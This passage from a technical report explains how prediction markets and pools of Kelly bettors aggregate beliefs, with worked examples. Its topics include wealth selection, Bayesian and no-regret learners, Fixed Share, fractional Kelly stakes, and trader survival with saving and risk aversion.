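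This is consistent with the log-loss bound, which compares the market with its best bettor rather than with the truth. Suppose that 1,000 rounds produce 600 Yeses. The 0.8 bettor's total log loss is 777.7, and the market's is 778.4, higher by ln 2, the most the bound allows. A forecaster who knew q would have had a log loss of 673.0. If the price had stayed at 0.55, the market's log loss would have been 678.1, so settling bets for 1,000 rounds increased it by about 100.

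Dindo and Massari (2019), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies*, distinguish the most accurate single belief in a market from the most accurate blend of its beliefs. Here the best single belief is 0.8, but a blend with 40 per cent weight on 0.3 and 60 per cent on 0.8 gives the true probability, 0.6. They argue that when the market selects one winner, it loses the accuracy it could have had from opposite errors cancelling out. Bayesian averaging of statistical models has the same limitation, which is why Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls it "soft model selection".

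Selection can also make the market more efficient when nobody is right. If the 0.3 bettor had started with 99 per cent of the money, the opening price would have been 0.305 and inefficiency would have fallen from 0.185 to 0.105. Inefficiency ends at the winner's relative entropy wherever the price began, so whether the market improves depends on how accurate the opening price was.

If two beliefs are equally close to the truth, neither bettor ends up with the wealth for good. Suppose the coin is fair and the beliefs are 0.4 and 0.6. Each Yes multiplies the ratio of the second bettor's wealth to the first's by 3/2, and each No multiplies it by 2/3, so the log ratio is a random walk with no drift. Each bettor repeatedly comes to hold nearly all the money, and the price never settles, as Blume and Easley show. It spends most of its time close to 0.4 or 0.6, where Cleo earns about 0.02 a round.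 In this example the truth lies between the two beliefs. With three possible outcomes, the tied beliefs can all lie on the same side of the truth, and then even the long-run average of the prices is wrong, as Blume and Easley point out.

### What the selection argument needs

With a fixed truth, fixed beliefs and full Kelly stakes, the price converges to the true probability q if and only if some of the starting wealth is on beliefs arbitrarily close to q. When the number of bettors is finite, at least one of them has to be exactly right. If several are, Blume and Easley (2008) note in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that their combined share of the wealth goes to one and the price still converges to q. These bettors all make the same bets, so the ratios of their wealth never change, and the wealth need not end up with a single person.

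The correct bettor ends up with the wealth even after starting poor, but it takes longer. In the earlier example, where the true probability is 0.55, a correct bettor who starts with a millionth of the money needs about 2,800 rounds to have as much as the bettor who believes 0.50. The price stays close to 0.50 until late in that period.

When nobody in a market is right, its mistakes can attract people who know better. This supports the selection argument when the mistake is large, but a smaller mistake gives newcomers less reason to join and takes longer to correct. If someone who knows that q is 0.6 joins at a price of 0.8 with a millionth of the money, they match the 0.8 bettor's wealth in about 130 rounds. If the only remaining bettor on a fair coin believes 0.505, a newcomer who knows the coin is fair and starts with the same share needs about 276,000 rounds.

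## Forecasters who learn while they bet

Dora, the Bayesian observer who thought it equally likely that the coin's chance of Yes was 0.8 or 0.4, has so far only watched. If she now joins the pool with a dollar and always bets her current probability, she starts by putting 60 cents on Yes. If she instead gave Ann and Bob 50 cents each to bet for her, Ann would put 40 cents on Yes and Bob 20, for the same total. Settlement then changes how the money is divided between the two accounts just as Bayes' rule changes the probabilities Dora gives to 0.8 and 0.4, so the next bets match too.

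A Bayesian learner therefore bets like a fund that divides its money among bettors with fixed beliefs and never moves money between them. Easley and colleagues use this fact in a proof. After any number of rounds, the learner's wealth is the average, weighted by the prior, of what bettors who each held one hypothesis would have made from the same starting money. To find the price in a market of such learners, we can replace each learner with fixed-belief bettors, each starting with the learner's wealth times the prior probability of one hypothesis. The results of the previous section apply unchanged. For instance, a single learner who starts out thinking every probability equally likely sets the same prices as a crowd whose starting money is spread evenly across all beliefs.

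Learning does change who ends up with the money. In one of Easley and colleagues' simulations, the true probability is 0.7 and two Bayesians start with equal wealth. The first gives equal weight to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second gives equal weight to those three values and 0.5. Eventually only the money that started on 0.7 matters. That was a third of the first learner's money and a quarter of the second's, so they end up with about 57 and 43 per cent of the wealth. The price goes to 0.7, and wealth stops moving between them because they now make the same bets.

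### Regret and survival

A forecaster's regret is the amount by which their total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed forecast chosen with hindsight, which is simply the proportion of Yeses that occurred. The ratio of two bettors' wealth depends on the difference between their log losses, and the hindsight forecast is the same for both, so it cancels. If R_i is bettor i's regret after t rounds, then

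ln(w_i/w_j) after t rounds = ln(w_i/w_j) at the start + R_j − R_i.

This holds exactly in every round, whatever the outcomes. If two bettors start with equal money and one has 4.6 more regret than the other, the one with more regret has a hundredth as much money. Easley and colleagues conclude that a forecaster survives if and only if their regret stays within a constant of every rival's.

Even someone who knows the true probability has some regret. If 53 of 100 tosses of a fair coin come up Yes, a forecast of 0.53 would have scored better than 0.5. With two outcomes, this regret averages about one half, however long the betting lasts. By the log-loss bound, a Bayesian whose hypotheses include the truth has at most ln(1/λ) more regret than someone who knows the true probability, where λ is the prior probability of the truth.

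Learning theorists have designed rules that need no list of hypotheses. They call a rule "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds for every possible sequence of outcomes, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. The best such rules have regret of order log t after t rounds. One of them starts with every probability equally likely and applies Bayes' rule, which gives a regret of about ½ ln t when there is one unknown probability.

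Despite that excellent record, this learner can lose everything in a market. In the previous section, Cleo bet on a fair coin at this learner's prices and multiplied her money by 8 in 100 rounds and by 80 in 10,000. A Bayesian who started with half their weight on 0.5 and half on 0.6 would always have at least half as much money as Cleo if they both started with the same amount. So if the two learners started with equal money, the second would have at least 4 times as much as the first after 100 rounds and 40 times as much after 10,000. The first learner's losses of about 1/(2t) a round add up without limit. The second's total loss is finite because its error shrinks exponentially.

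Constant factors in regret also matter. Suppose an event has three possible outcomes. One learner assumes that two of them are equally likely, while another estimates all the probabilities from the data. The first learner's regret is about ½ ln t, and the second's is about ln t. If the first learner's assumption is correct, the second learner's share of wealth goes to zero.

Selection of this kind makes little difference to where the price ends up, since both learners would have brought it to the truth. But the price gets there faster, as it did when a bettor who knew q joined the crowd in the previous section.

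### When some forecasters are nearly right

So far, the true probability has been the same in every round. Badulina, Shatilovich and Zhitlukhin (2024) drop that assumption in *On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets*. They let the chance of each outcome depend on everything that has happened before, as long as it never falls below some positive level. Bettors can follow any strategy that doesn't depend on future outcomes, and they don't have to stake all their wealth.

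Under their condition, a forecaster survives against any rivals if the sum of the forecaster's squared errors over infinitely many rounds is finite. The condition is also necessary for a forecaster who always stakes at least some fixed fraction of their wealth. An error that shrinks like t to the power −0.6 in round t meets the condition, but one that shrinks like 1/√t just fails, which is why learning from a sample alone doesn't guarantee survival.

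If one such survivor keeps staking at least a fixed fraction, and never forecasts arbitrarily close to zero, the sum of the market price's squared errors is also finite. The price therefore converges to the true probability, whatever the other bettors do and even if nobody knows which forecaster is right. Cleo's total expected log gain is then finite even if she bets for ever.

A market can therefore cope with a changing world if at least one of its forecasters can. That forecaster may take a few rounds to adapt after each change, as long as the changes eventually stop. If they never stop and each causes a similar error, the sum of the forecaster's squared errors is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

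### Priors that omit the truth

If a Bayesian's prior excludes the truth, the Bayesian settles on the closest hypothesis it includes, and from then on regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Easley and colleagues prove that this learner's share of wealth falls to zero when it bets against any no-regret learner, however close that hypothesis is to the truth.

This can take a long time, because the no-regret learner also makes errors. Suppose two bettors bet on a fair coin. One has settled on a probability of 0.6, and the other started by treating every probability as equally likely. On average, the second overtakes the first after about 70 rounds. If the first had settled on 0.51, it would take about 21,000 rounds. Easley and colleagues bound the survival time of a learner whose best hypothesis is off by ε. The bound is of order 1/ε³ against a rival with logarithmic regret and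 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows as √t.

In another simulation, the true probability was 0.7, but a Bayesian considered only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The rival's list included 0.7, and it used UCB, a rule that bets on one hypothesis at a time and favours those that have done well or that it has seldom tried. The Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, but after a million rounds the rival held almost all of it. When both lists included the true probability, the Bayesian drove out the UCB learner instead.

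Learning more slowly can also help when the prior is wrong. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, studies a learner who moves only a fraction α of the way from the old probabilities to those given by Bayes' rule. The next section shows that bettors who stake part of their wealth produce the same slower updating. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, and this learner and a Bayesian both consider only 0.4 and 0.7. The Bayesian settles on 0.4. With α at 0.2, the slower learner's forecast never settles, but it is between 0.4 and 0.6 most of the time. That is closer to the truth than the Bayesian's forecast, so the slower learner ends up with all the wealth. In this example, the slower learner wins with any α below 2/3.

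The risk in this approach is limited, because a Bayesian with the same hypotheses never drives the under-reacting learner out of the market. With two equally weighted hypotheses and an α of 0.2, Massari's bound implies that the learner's wealth relative to the Bayesian's never falls below 1/32 of its starting value. The Bayesian could avoid the problem by considering every probability between 0.4 and 0.7, but would then learn at the slower rate. If one of the two original hypotheses were true, the under-reacting learner would drive this Bayesian out.

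However, under-reaction isn't the best rule in every market. In *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023) simulated four learners who considered only two possible probabilities for an outcome, 0.3 and 0.8. One was Bayesian, one under-reacted, one remembered only the last outcome, and one averaged the under-reacting learner's last ten forecasts. When the true probability was 0.6, the averaging learner took the wealth. When it was 0.25, below both hypotheses, no blend of the two could improve on 0.3, and everyone except the forgetful learner survived. But the forgetful learner can beat the averaging ones if each outcome's probability depends on the previous outcome, because averaging smooths away real changes. Bottazzi and colleagues found no general ranking of the rules.

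### Small errors in updating

Suppose a learner does have the truth on the list but makes small random errors in applying Bayes' rule. In each round, with equal chances, the learner either gives the new evidence a weight of 1+η and the accumulated evidence 1−η, or the other way round. Although these errors average zero, Easley and colleagues prove that the learner never settles on the truth and that the learner's share of wealth shrinks toward zero against any rival who does.

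Old evidence fades because the errors multiply. An old observation's weight is multiplied by 1−η about as often as by 1+η, and one of each multiplies it by 1−η², which is less than one. When η is 0.1, the typical weight halves about every 140 rounds. If a learner is comparing 0.5 with 0.6 as the probability of heads for a fair coin, 140 rounds of evidence favor 0.5 by only about 17 to 1, so the wrong hypothesis keeps coming back.

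The theorem holds for any η above zero, but the damage depends heavily on the size of η. With η at 0.01, the half-life is nearly 14,000 rounds, which provide enough evidence to push the wrong hypothesis's probability down to around e^−280. Regret still grows forever, but so slowly that no real market would last long enough for the growth to be noticeable.

### A shift in the true probability

A learner who starts with a perfect prior and updates consistently can still fail if the true probability changes. Suppose the learner gives equal starting weights to hypotheses of 0.75 and 0.25, the values Easley and colleagues use. Each Yes multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three, and each No divides them by three. Suppose also that the true probability is 0.75 for 100 rounds and 0.25 afterwards, and that the outcomes occur in exactly those proportions.

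By round 100, there have been 75 Yeses and 25 Noes, and the odds are 3^50 to one, or about 7 × 10^23. After the shift, the odds fall as fast as they rose, so they return to even only after another 100 rounds. The first column of prices below is for this learner, and also for a market with two stubborn bettors. The second is for a repaired version of Bayes' rule, explained below, and the third is for a learner who initially considered every probability equally likely.

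| Rounds since the shift | Plain Bayes, two hypotheses | Regularised Bayes, two hypotheses | Every probability at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.75 | at most 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

In the market with two stubborn bettors, the price hardly moves for 90 rounds and then drops sharply. While the price is stuck at 0.75, Cleo's growth rate is 0.55 a round, which doubles her money in less than a round and a half. Just before the shift, she had almost nothing to gain. The bettor who believes 0.25 is now right but has too little money to affect the price.

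If the first period had lasted 1,000 rounds, the recovery would have taken another 1,000. The regret is linear because the delay is proportional to past success. In Easley and colleagues' version, the shift comes two-thirds of the way through, and the learner still favours the wrong hypothesis at the end.

The learner who started with every probability starts adjusting immediately but never fully catches up, because the first 100 rounds stay in the average. After 300 rounds under the new probability, the price is still 0.38 and Cleo earns about 0.035 a round.

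### Two repairs

Easley and colleagues' first fix keeps the weight on each hypothesis from getting too close to zero. After each Bayesian update, the learner adds a small amount to every weight and rescales the weights to sum to one. The amount shrinks over time as 1/t². If the shift comes after 100 rounds, the weight on 0.25 is at least about 1/10,000 at that point, and the two hypotheses reach equal weight within about 17 more rounds. If the shift comes after 1,000 rounds, this takes at most about 25.

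When the true probability doesn't shift, regret stays below a constant with high probability, as it does for a plain Bayesian. The additions shrink fast enough that the total log loss they add is finite. With two hypotheses, that total is at most about 2.3, however many rounds there are. If the true probability differs across n periods, regret over T rounds is of order n log T, provided that every one of those probabilities is on the learner's list.

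The second repair is for a list that omits the truth. The learner bets as a Bayesian while tracking how a no-regret rule would have done, and switches to that rule permanently if the Bayesian results fall too far behind. Easley and colleagues let the gap that triggers the switch grow slightly faster than √t. If the truth is on the list, the chance of a mistaken switch within T rounds is at most 1/T, and expected regret stays below a constant. In the worst case, regret is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

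That threshold is very cautious. Suppose a learner with two equally weighted hypotheses has settled on 0.6 for a fair coin, the horizon is ten million rounds, and forecasts never go below 0.1. The learner switches only after more than a million rounds, having lost about 23,000 in log loss and practically all their wealth. The worst-case guarantee still holds, but sublinear regret doesn't ensure that a learner survives.

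A much lower threshold would give the same protection against mistaken switches. Under the Bayesian's own probabilities, the chance that the paper rule ever earns X times as much as the Bayesian is at most 1/X, because nobody can expect to profit against someone whose probabilities are right. If the true hypothesis has a prior of one half, the actual chance is at most 2/X. Setting X to 2T makes that at most 1/T, and for ten million rounds the threshold is a log loss of 16.8. The learner in the example would switch after about a thousand rounds.

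Easley and colleagues did not simulate either repair, but the first resembles an older method with a longer record, Herbster and Warmuth's Fixed Share. In each round, Fixed Share takes a constant fraction of every forecaster's weight and divides it equally among all of them. If the fraction is 1 per cent and there are two forecasters, the weaker one always has at least half a per cent of the weight, and catches up about ten rounds after a shift, however long the previous period lasted. However, the sharing keeps adding to log loss even when there is no shift, by up to 0.005 a round, or 5 over 1,000 rounds. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, add that the user has to choose the fraction in advance, and that a poor choice makes regret grow linearly.

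### Is it worth keeping dissenters?

Whether redistributing weight improves forecasts depends on how often the best forecaster changes. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) compares ways of combining forecasts of hard-drive failures. The plain Bayesian mixture, which is the market described in earlier sections, finished with a log loss about 3 higher than the best single forecaster's. Fixed Share beat that forecaster by 394 to 420 in the quarterly contest and by more than 500 in the yearly one, at every setting that redistributed at least 1/T of the weight per round. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) adopts Fixed Share because, under plain multiplicative updating, a forecaster who has fallen far behind cannot recover much weight even after becoming the best.

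In other data, switching between forecasters gains little. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) reports that no adaptive method beat the best fixed forecaster on any of four real data streams. In each stream, one forecaster led throughout. Even with perfect hindsight, a few well-timed switches would have saved no more than 0.0014 a round, compared with 0.284 in an artificial example built to reward switching.

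The process that makes a market efficient in a stable world also makes it slow to respond to a surprise. Selection improves the price by taking money from bettors who are wrong now, but some of them may be right later. A single learner can guard against this by keeping a little weight on every hypothesis, as the Fixed Share algorithm does. In a market of separate bettors, the equivalent would be a wealth tax with the revenue paid out equally, and the bettor who is currently right would pay most of it.

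New money can also speed up the market's adjustment. If someone who believes 0.25 joins just after the shift with a millionth of the wealth, they match the 0.75 bettor's wealth in about 25 rounds instead of 100. But they would need to recognise the shift, which looks much like a run of bad luck in the early rounds.

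## When forecasters stake only part of their wealth

Practitioners often find Kelly's stakes too volatile and bet a fixed fraction of them, such as a half or a quarter. Write c for the fraction. In the contract version of the market, a bettor whose belief s is above the price p then spends c(s−p)/(1−p) of their wealth on Yes contracts. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a full Kelly bettor with a milder belief would make the same bet. Let

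s′ = cs + (1−c)p.

Subtracting p from both sides gives s′ − p = c(s−p), so (s′−p)/(1−p) equals c(s−p)/(1−p). The same substitution works for bets on No. A fractional Kelly bettor therefore bets like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is a weighted average of their own belief and the price. For example, if the price is 0.6 and Ann believes 0.8 but bets half the full Kelly stake, she spends a quarter of her wealth on Yes, as a full Kelly bettor who believed 0.7 would.

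The blend makes sense for a forecaster who thinks the price reflects information she lacks. If Ann's belief rests on 10 tosses she has seen, and she thinks the price reflects 40 others, a Bayesian calculation gives her belief a weight of 10/50, so c is 0.2. Giving weight to other people's forecasts is often wise. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online sports forecasting contest in which the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of participants.

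### The price and the settlement

A bettor with wealth w who uses a fraction c places the same bets as a full Kelly bettor with wealth cw. The price is therefore still an average of beliefs, with weights equal to wealth times fraction:

p = (c_1 w_1 s_1 + … + c_N w_N s_N) / (c_1 w_1 + … + c_N w_N).

If Ann (0.8) and Bob (0.4) have equal wealth but Bob bets only half of what Kelly's rule recommends, the price is 0.667 instead of 0.6. If everyone bets the same fraction c of the Kelly amount, c cancels, and the price is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities, as before.

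Settlement does change. After a Yes, bettor i's share becomes

(1−c) w_i + c (w_i s_i / p),

so it moves only a fraction c of the way to the share that Bayes' rule would give. This is how Massari's under-reacting learner updates, and a market with a common c sets the same prices as that learner.

The log-loss guarantee survives in a weaker form. If x is the probability bettor i gave to the outcome divided by the market's, their wealth multiplies by 1−c+cx, and the logarithm of that is at least c ln x. Adding up the rounds as before gives

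L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)/c.

If a hundred bettors start with equal wealth and c is 0.2, the market's total log loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most 23, compared with 4.6 when c is 1.

### A hundred cautious bettors

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation of a hundred bettors and a fair coin with c set to 0.2. Over 150 rounds, the proportion of Yeses settled towards 0.5, but the price kept moving. The price closely followed a discounted frequency of Yeses, in which each outcome counts 0.96 times as much as the one after it, so an outcome 17 rounds old has half the weight of the latest. They chose 0.96 by hand to fit the price. At the end, wealth was spread much more evenly across beliefs than in the Beta curve for 69 Yeses and 81 Noes.

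The spread of wealth explains the discounting. Let V be the wealth-weighted variance of the bettors' beliefs. A Yes raises the price by cV/p and a No lowers it by cV/(1−p), so the latest outcome has a weight of cV/(p(1−p)) in the new price. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and c is 0.2, that weight starts at 0.067. V then shrinks by about c²V²/(q(1−q)) a round, and the weight is about 0.022 after 150 rounds. Its average over the run is just under the 0.04 implied by a discount factor of 0.96.

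The factor of 0.96 therefore describes those 150 rounds, and a longer run would need a factor closer to 1. If forecasters of every belief start with some money, V keeps shrinking and the price still converges to the truth. Cleo's expected growth rate eventually falls as 1/(2c(2−c)t). This is the same power law as with full stakes, but her growth rate at a given time is a third higher with half stakes and 2.8 times as high when c is 0.2. The power law also takes longer to set in when stakes are smaller. On a fair coin, V halves after about 3/c² rounds, which is 75 rounds when c is 0.2 and 30,000 when c is 0.01.

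### The 0.3 and 0.8 bettors again

Staking only part of one's wealth can help more when there are few beliefs and none is correct. With a true probability of 0.6 and full stakes, the 0.3 bettor lost everything to the 0.8 bettor by betting too much on No. At half stakes and a price near 0.8, the 0.3 bettor bets as if the probability were 0.55, halfway between their own belief and the price and close to the truth. Their wealth multiplies by 0.69 after a Yes and by 2.25 after a No. Its expected logarithm therefore rises by 0.10 a round instead of falling by 0.087, so the 0.3 bettor recovers and the price comes back down.

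Kets and colleagues studied this pair with theorems and simulations. They proved that if the true probability q lies outside the range of the two traders' beliefs, the trader whose belief is nearer to q ends up with all the wealth, however cautiously both bet. If q lies between the beliefs, they proved only that when neither trader gains or loses wealth on average, either one trader already has all the wealth or the price equals q. They acknowledge that this identifies resting points but doesn't show much about where a fluctuating market spends its time. Their main claim was a conjecture that, as c goes to zero, the expected wealth shares of traders with beliefs s_1 < q < s_2 approach (s_2−q)/(s_2−s_1) and (q−s_1)/(s_2−s_1), which would make the expected price q.

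Each simulation ran a market for 100,000 rounds and averaged the last 10,000, and was repeated 1,000 times. With c at 0.01, the traders who believed 0.3 and 0.8 held about 0.4 and 0.6 of the wealth, respectively, and the average price was about 0.6, as conjectured. Highly risk-averse traders, who bet little for that reason, produced the same pattern.

Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, then found the exact condition for two such bettors to both survive. Each must gain on the other, in expected log wealth, when the other holds nearly all the money. If the bettors believe 0.3 and 0.8 and the true probability is 0.6, this condition holds whenever c is below about 0.85, so even a slight reduction in stakes lets the 0.3 bettor survive. If the true probability is 0.7, c must be below about 0.43, so with half stakes the 0.8 bettor still takes all the money.

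"Survive" has a weaker meaning in both papers than elsewhere in this report. Kets and colleagues require only that a trader's expected long-run wealth is positive. Bottazzi and Giachini require that a bettor's share doesn't go to zero for good, although it will eventually come arbitrarily close to zero and then recover. In the later *Betting, Selection, and Luck* (2019), Bottazzi and Giachini note that the definitions differ and conclude that the earlier results still hold.

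### How many beliefs can last?

If a third trader believes 0.5 and everyone uses the same c, the three can't all survive in the long run. Kets and colleagues added such a trader and found that all three survived with c at 0.01, and Bottazzi and Giachini likewise argue that everyone survives if the stakes are small enough. But in every round, the 0.5 trader's growth factor is an average of the other two traders' factors, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The logarithm of an average exceeds the average of the logarithms, so the 0.5 trader's log wealth steadily gains on the same weighted average of the other two traders' log wealth, whatever the outcomes.

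When the true probability is 0.6, the 0.3 trader disappears, because without the 0.8 trader the price would stay too low. When c is 0.01, the 0.3 trader's share shrinks by a factor of only about eight in 100,000 rounds, so it was still visible when the simulations ended. When c is 0.1, the decline is a hundred times faster, which fits the quick disappearance that Kets and colleagues saw as c rose.

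In general, only forecasters who hold the closest belief on either side of the truth can last. When many forecasters each stake only part of their wealth, the price therefore ends up moving between those two beliefs. If they staked all of it, the price would usually settle at one of them.

### Right on average, but still profitable to bet against

Bottazzi and Giachini prove that when two bettors survive, the price never settles but keeps returning arbitrarily close to each of their beliefs. They also reran the simulation of Kets and colleagues a million times with c at 0.01, and found that the average price differed from the truth for most of the true probabilities they tried. It deviated towards the belief with the lower relative entropy. They think Kets and colleagues missed this because the strong correlation between successive prices made their margins of error too wide.

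The conjecture about the limit was nevertheless right. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Wealth and price distribution by diffusive approximation in a repeated prediction market*, replaced the separate rounds with a continuous random process, an approximation that becomes exact as c goes to zero. In that limit, the average price approaches q and the fluctuations disappear. The long-run figures below, for beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8 and a true probability of 0.6, come from the same approximation, except in the first row, where the price settles at 0.8.

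| Fraction of Kelly's stake | Average price | Typical distance of price from 0.6 | Cleo's growth rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.20 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.600 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |

At a tenth of Kelly's stake, the average price is almost exactly right, yet Cleo doubles her money about every 105 rounds, faster than she would at a constant price of 0.55. She buys Yes when the price is below 0.6 and No when it is above, so she profits from errors in both directions, even though they nearly cancel out in the average. Averaging many prices can therefore give a good forecast even when the market is inefficient.

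Smaller stakes reduce her profit, but they make a market that starts far from the truth take longer to correct. Near 0.6, the price's expected error halves about every 2.8/c rounds, which is 28 rounds when c is 0.1 and 277 when it is 0.01.

Few people are that cautious, either. Bottazzi and Giachini calculate that a c of 0.01 corresponds to a relative risk aversion of roughly 75 to 120, where a full Kelly bettor has 1. In an experiment by Holt and Laury, at most 6 per cent of participants had a risk aversion above 1.37. Bottazzi and Giachini regard half and quarter stakes as more realistic, and at those levels the average price can be noticeably wrong. In one of their examples, the true probability is 0.2, the forecasters believe 0.1 and 0.32, and c is 0.96. The average price is 0.319, which is further from the true probability than the forecast of 0.1.

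The market does well, however, when measured by relative entropy. Bottazzi and Giachini prove that if both bettors survive, the price's average relative entropy is no higher than that of either belief. Cleo therefore earns no more in the long run than she would against the better of the two alone.

### Learning from the price

Bettors who blend their own view with the price can be seen as learning from it. Dindo and Massari model this in a market where traders also consume and save, and find the same effect. If at least two traders with opposite errors give the market price enough weight, the price never settles but is more accurate than the best trader's own view. As traders come to rely almost entirely on the market, the price approaches the truth. If they all relied on it completely, nobody would contribute an opinion of their own, and any price would be possible.

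It matters that the traders keep contributing those opinions. Bottazzi and Giachini consider a bettor who abandons their own belief after the first round and then adopts the previous price each time. In the paper's calculations, this copier does well if they are too small to affect the market. But suppose the only other bettor always believes the probability is 0.8. Each new price is then an average of the last price and 0.8, so it can only rise, whatever the outcomes, and it ends at 0.8. This happens even if the copier started out knowing the true probability.

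Copying the richest bettor is worse for the copier than betting the current price. In an example from *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari 2017), Yes and No alternate, and two traders put the probability of Yes at 1/3 and 2/3. The copier uses the richer trader's probability, or 1/2 when the two are equally rich. The copier always switches one round too late, and every two rounds loses a quarter of their wealth relative to the other two. A trader who bets the current price keeps a constant share of the wealth in a pool like this one.

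Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that bettors adjust c by experience, raising it when they do better than the market and lowering it when they do worse. A simple way to do this is to keep half their money in cash, bet the other half at full Kelly stakes, and never transfer money between the two. The bettor can't lose more than half of their starting wealth, and always has at least half the wealth that full Kelly betting would have produced.

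This protects the bettor, but it doesn't improve the price. If the 0.3 and 0.8 bettors both did it, only the halves they bet with would affect the price, and those would behave like an ordinary Kelly market. The 0.3 bettor would keep half their money in cash, and the price would still go to 0.8.

### Stakes larger than Kelly's

When bettors are less risk averse than Kelly's rule implies, luck can decide who wins. In the earlier example of a fair coin and beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6, neither bettor wins for good at full Kelly stakes. Suppose instead that both have a relative risk aversion of 0.5. When the price is near 0.6, the 0.4 bettor stakes like a Kelly bettor who believes 0.23, and so tends to fall further behind. The 0.6 bettor likewise tends to fall further behind when the price is near 0.4. By the criteria in *Betting, Selection, and Luck*, one of them must eventually take all the wealth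 for good, with early luck largely determining which, and Cleo can then earn 0.02 a round forever.

Risk-neutral bettors are the extreme case. They care only about expected profit and put everything on whichever outcome looks underpriced. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that their price need not be close to the average belief. Kets and colleagues describe it as a quantile of the beliefs, a level that a certain share of them exceed. Suppose that 30 of 100 equally rich bettors think the probability of Yes is 0.9 and the other 70 think it is 0.2. The average belief is 0.41, but 30 per cent of the money goes on Yes, so the price is 0.3. The first toss then bankrupts one of the two groups, and the price jumps to 0.9 or 0.2 and stays there.

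## Asset markets with saving, differing risk aversion and missing contracts

Bettors in the pool either bet their winnings in the next round or keep them in cash, so only their forecasts and stakes can change their share of the wealth. Investors also spend some of their wealth, so an accurate forecaster who spends heavily may end up poorer than a bad forecaster who saves.

Blume and Easley add spending to the pool. Each trader has logarithmic utility and a discount factor β, which is the value of satisfaction in the next round as a fraction of its value now. A higher β means more patience. In each round, traders consume a fraction 1−β of their wealth and divide the rest between Yes and No in proportion to their beliefs. If β is the same for everyone, spending shrinks all fortunes by the same proportion, and wealth shares still follow Bayes' rule.

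### Equally patient traders

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000, for a standard model of a stock market, that if some traders have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, then everyone who survives has correct beliefs. Blume and Easley extended the result in 2006 to any economy that meets three conditions:

- Markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy a contract on every possible outcome.
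- The total amount to consume neither grows without limit nor shrinks to nothing.
- All traders have the same discount factor.

Under these conditions only the traders with the most accurate beliefs survive, however they feel about risk. (Here "survive" has a weak sense: a trader survives unless their consumption goes to zero for good.)

Risk aversion drops out for a reason that takes three steps to see.

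1. In a complete market, each trader buys consumption in every possible sequence of outcomes until its marginal utility, discounted and multiplied by the probability they give that sequence, is proportional to its price. All traders face the same prices, so prices cancel when we compare trader i with trader j:

   u_i′(c_i) / u_j′(c_j) = K × (β_j/β_i)^t × P_j/P_i.

Here c is consumption after t rounds, u′ is marginal utility, P is the probability a trader gave to everything that has happened, and K is a constant that depends on starting wealth.
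2. By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of the right-hand side grows at an average rate of k_j − k_i per round, where k_i = ln β_i − D(q||s_i). Blume and Easley call k_i the survival index.
3. If i has the lower index, the ratio of marginal utilities goes to infinity. Trader j can't consume more than the total, which is bounded, so j's marginal utility can't fall to zero. Trader i's marginal utility must then go to infinity, which happens only as i's consumption goes to zero.

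Utility functions appear only on the left side of the equation, so they affect how quickly a trader vanishes but not which trader vanishes. Once a rival holds nearly everything, the share of a trader with a relative risk aversion of 2 shrinks half as fast as that of a trader with logarithmic utility.

Saving explains why this result differs from the one in the previous section, where cautious stakes rescued the 0.3 bettor from the 0.8 bettor when the true probability was 0.6. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2019) separates the effect of betting on a trader's survival from the effect of saving. Suppose the 0.8 trader has nearly all the wealth, so that the price is 0.8, and the 0.3 trader has a relative risk aversion of 2. The 0.3 trader then bets as if the chance of Yes were 0.567, which is close to the truth, and these bets add 0.102 a round to their expected log wealth. But they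 also think No is greatly underpriced, so they expect to be rich and spend more now. They save about 14 per cent less than the 0.8 trader, which lowers their expected log wealth by 0.146 a round. Overall they lose 0.044 a round, exactly half of what they would lose with logarithmic utility. In the pool the bettors had no spending decision to make, so the cautious bettor kept the whole gain from betting.

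Even if only traders with accurate beliefs survive, contract prices need not equal probabilities. A contract that pays $1 in a bad year for the economy costs more than the probability of a bad year, because people value money more then. Blume and Easley therefore assume that total resources are constant when they ask whether prices are correct.

### A worse forecaster who saves more

When discount factors differ, the trader with the highest survival index ends up with the wealth, and patience can make up for bad forecasts. Suppose Cleo, who knows the coin is fair, now has as much money as Bob, who believes Yes has a chance of 0.4. Both have logarithmic utility, but Bob saves 98 per cent of his wealth each round and Cleo saves 95 per cent. Cleo's better bets raise her log wealth relative to Bob's by 0.020 a round on average, but his higher saving rate lowers it by 0.031. After about 430 rounds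 he typically has 99 times as much as she does, and the price is close to 0.4.

At that price her bets are as profitable as ever, but she spends more than she earns from them. The market stays inefficient even though someone who knows the true odds has traded in it from the start.

Small differences in saving matter because relative entropy is small for moderate errors. On a fair coin, saving 96 per cent instead of 95 makes up for a forecast that is off by seven percentage points.

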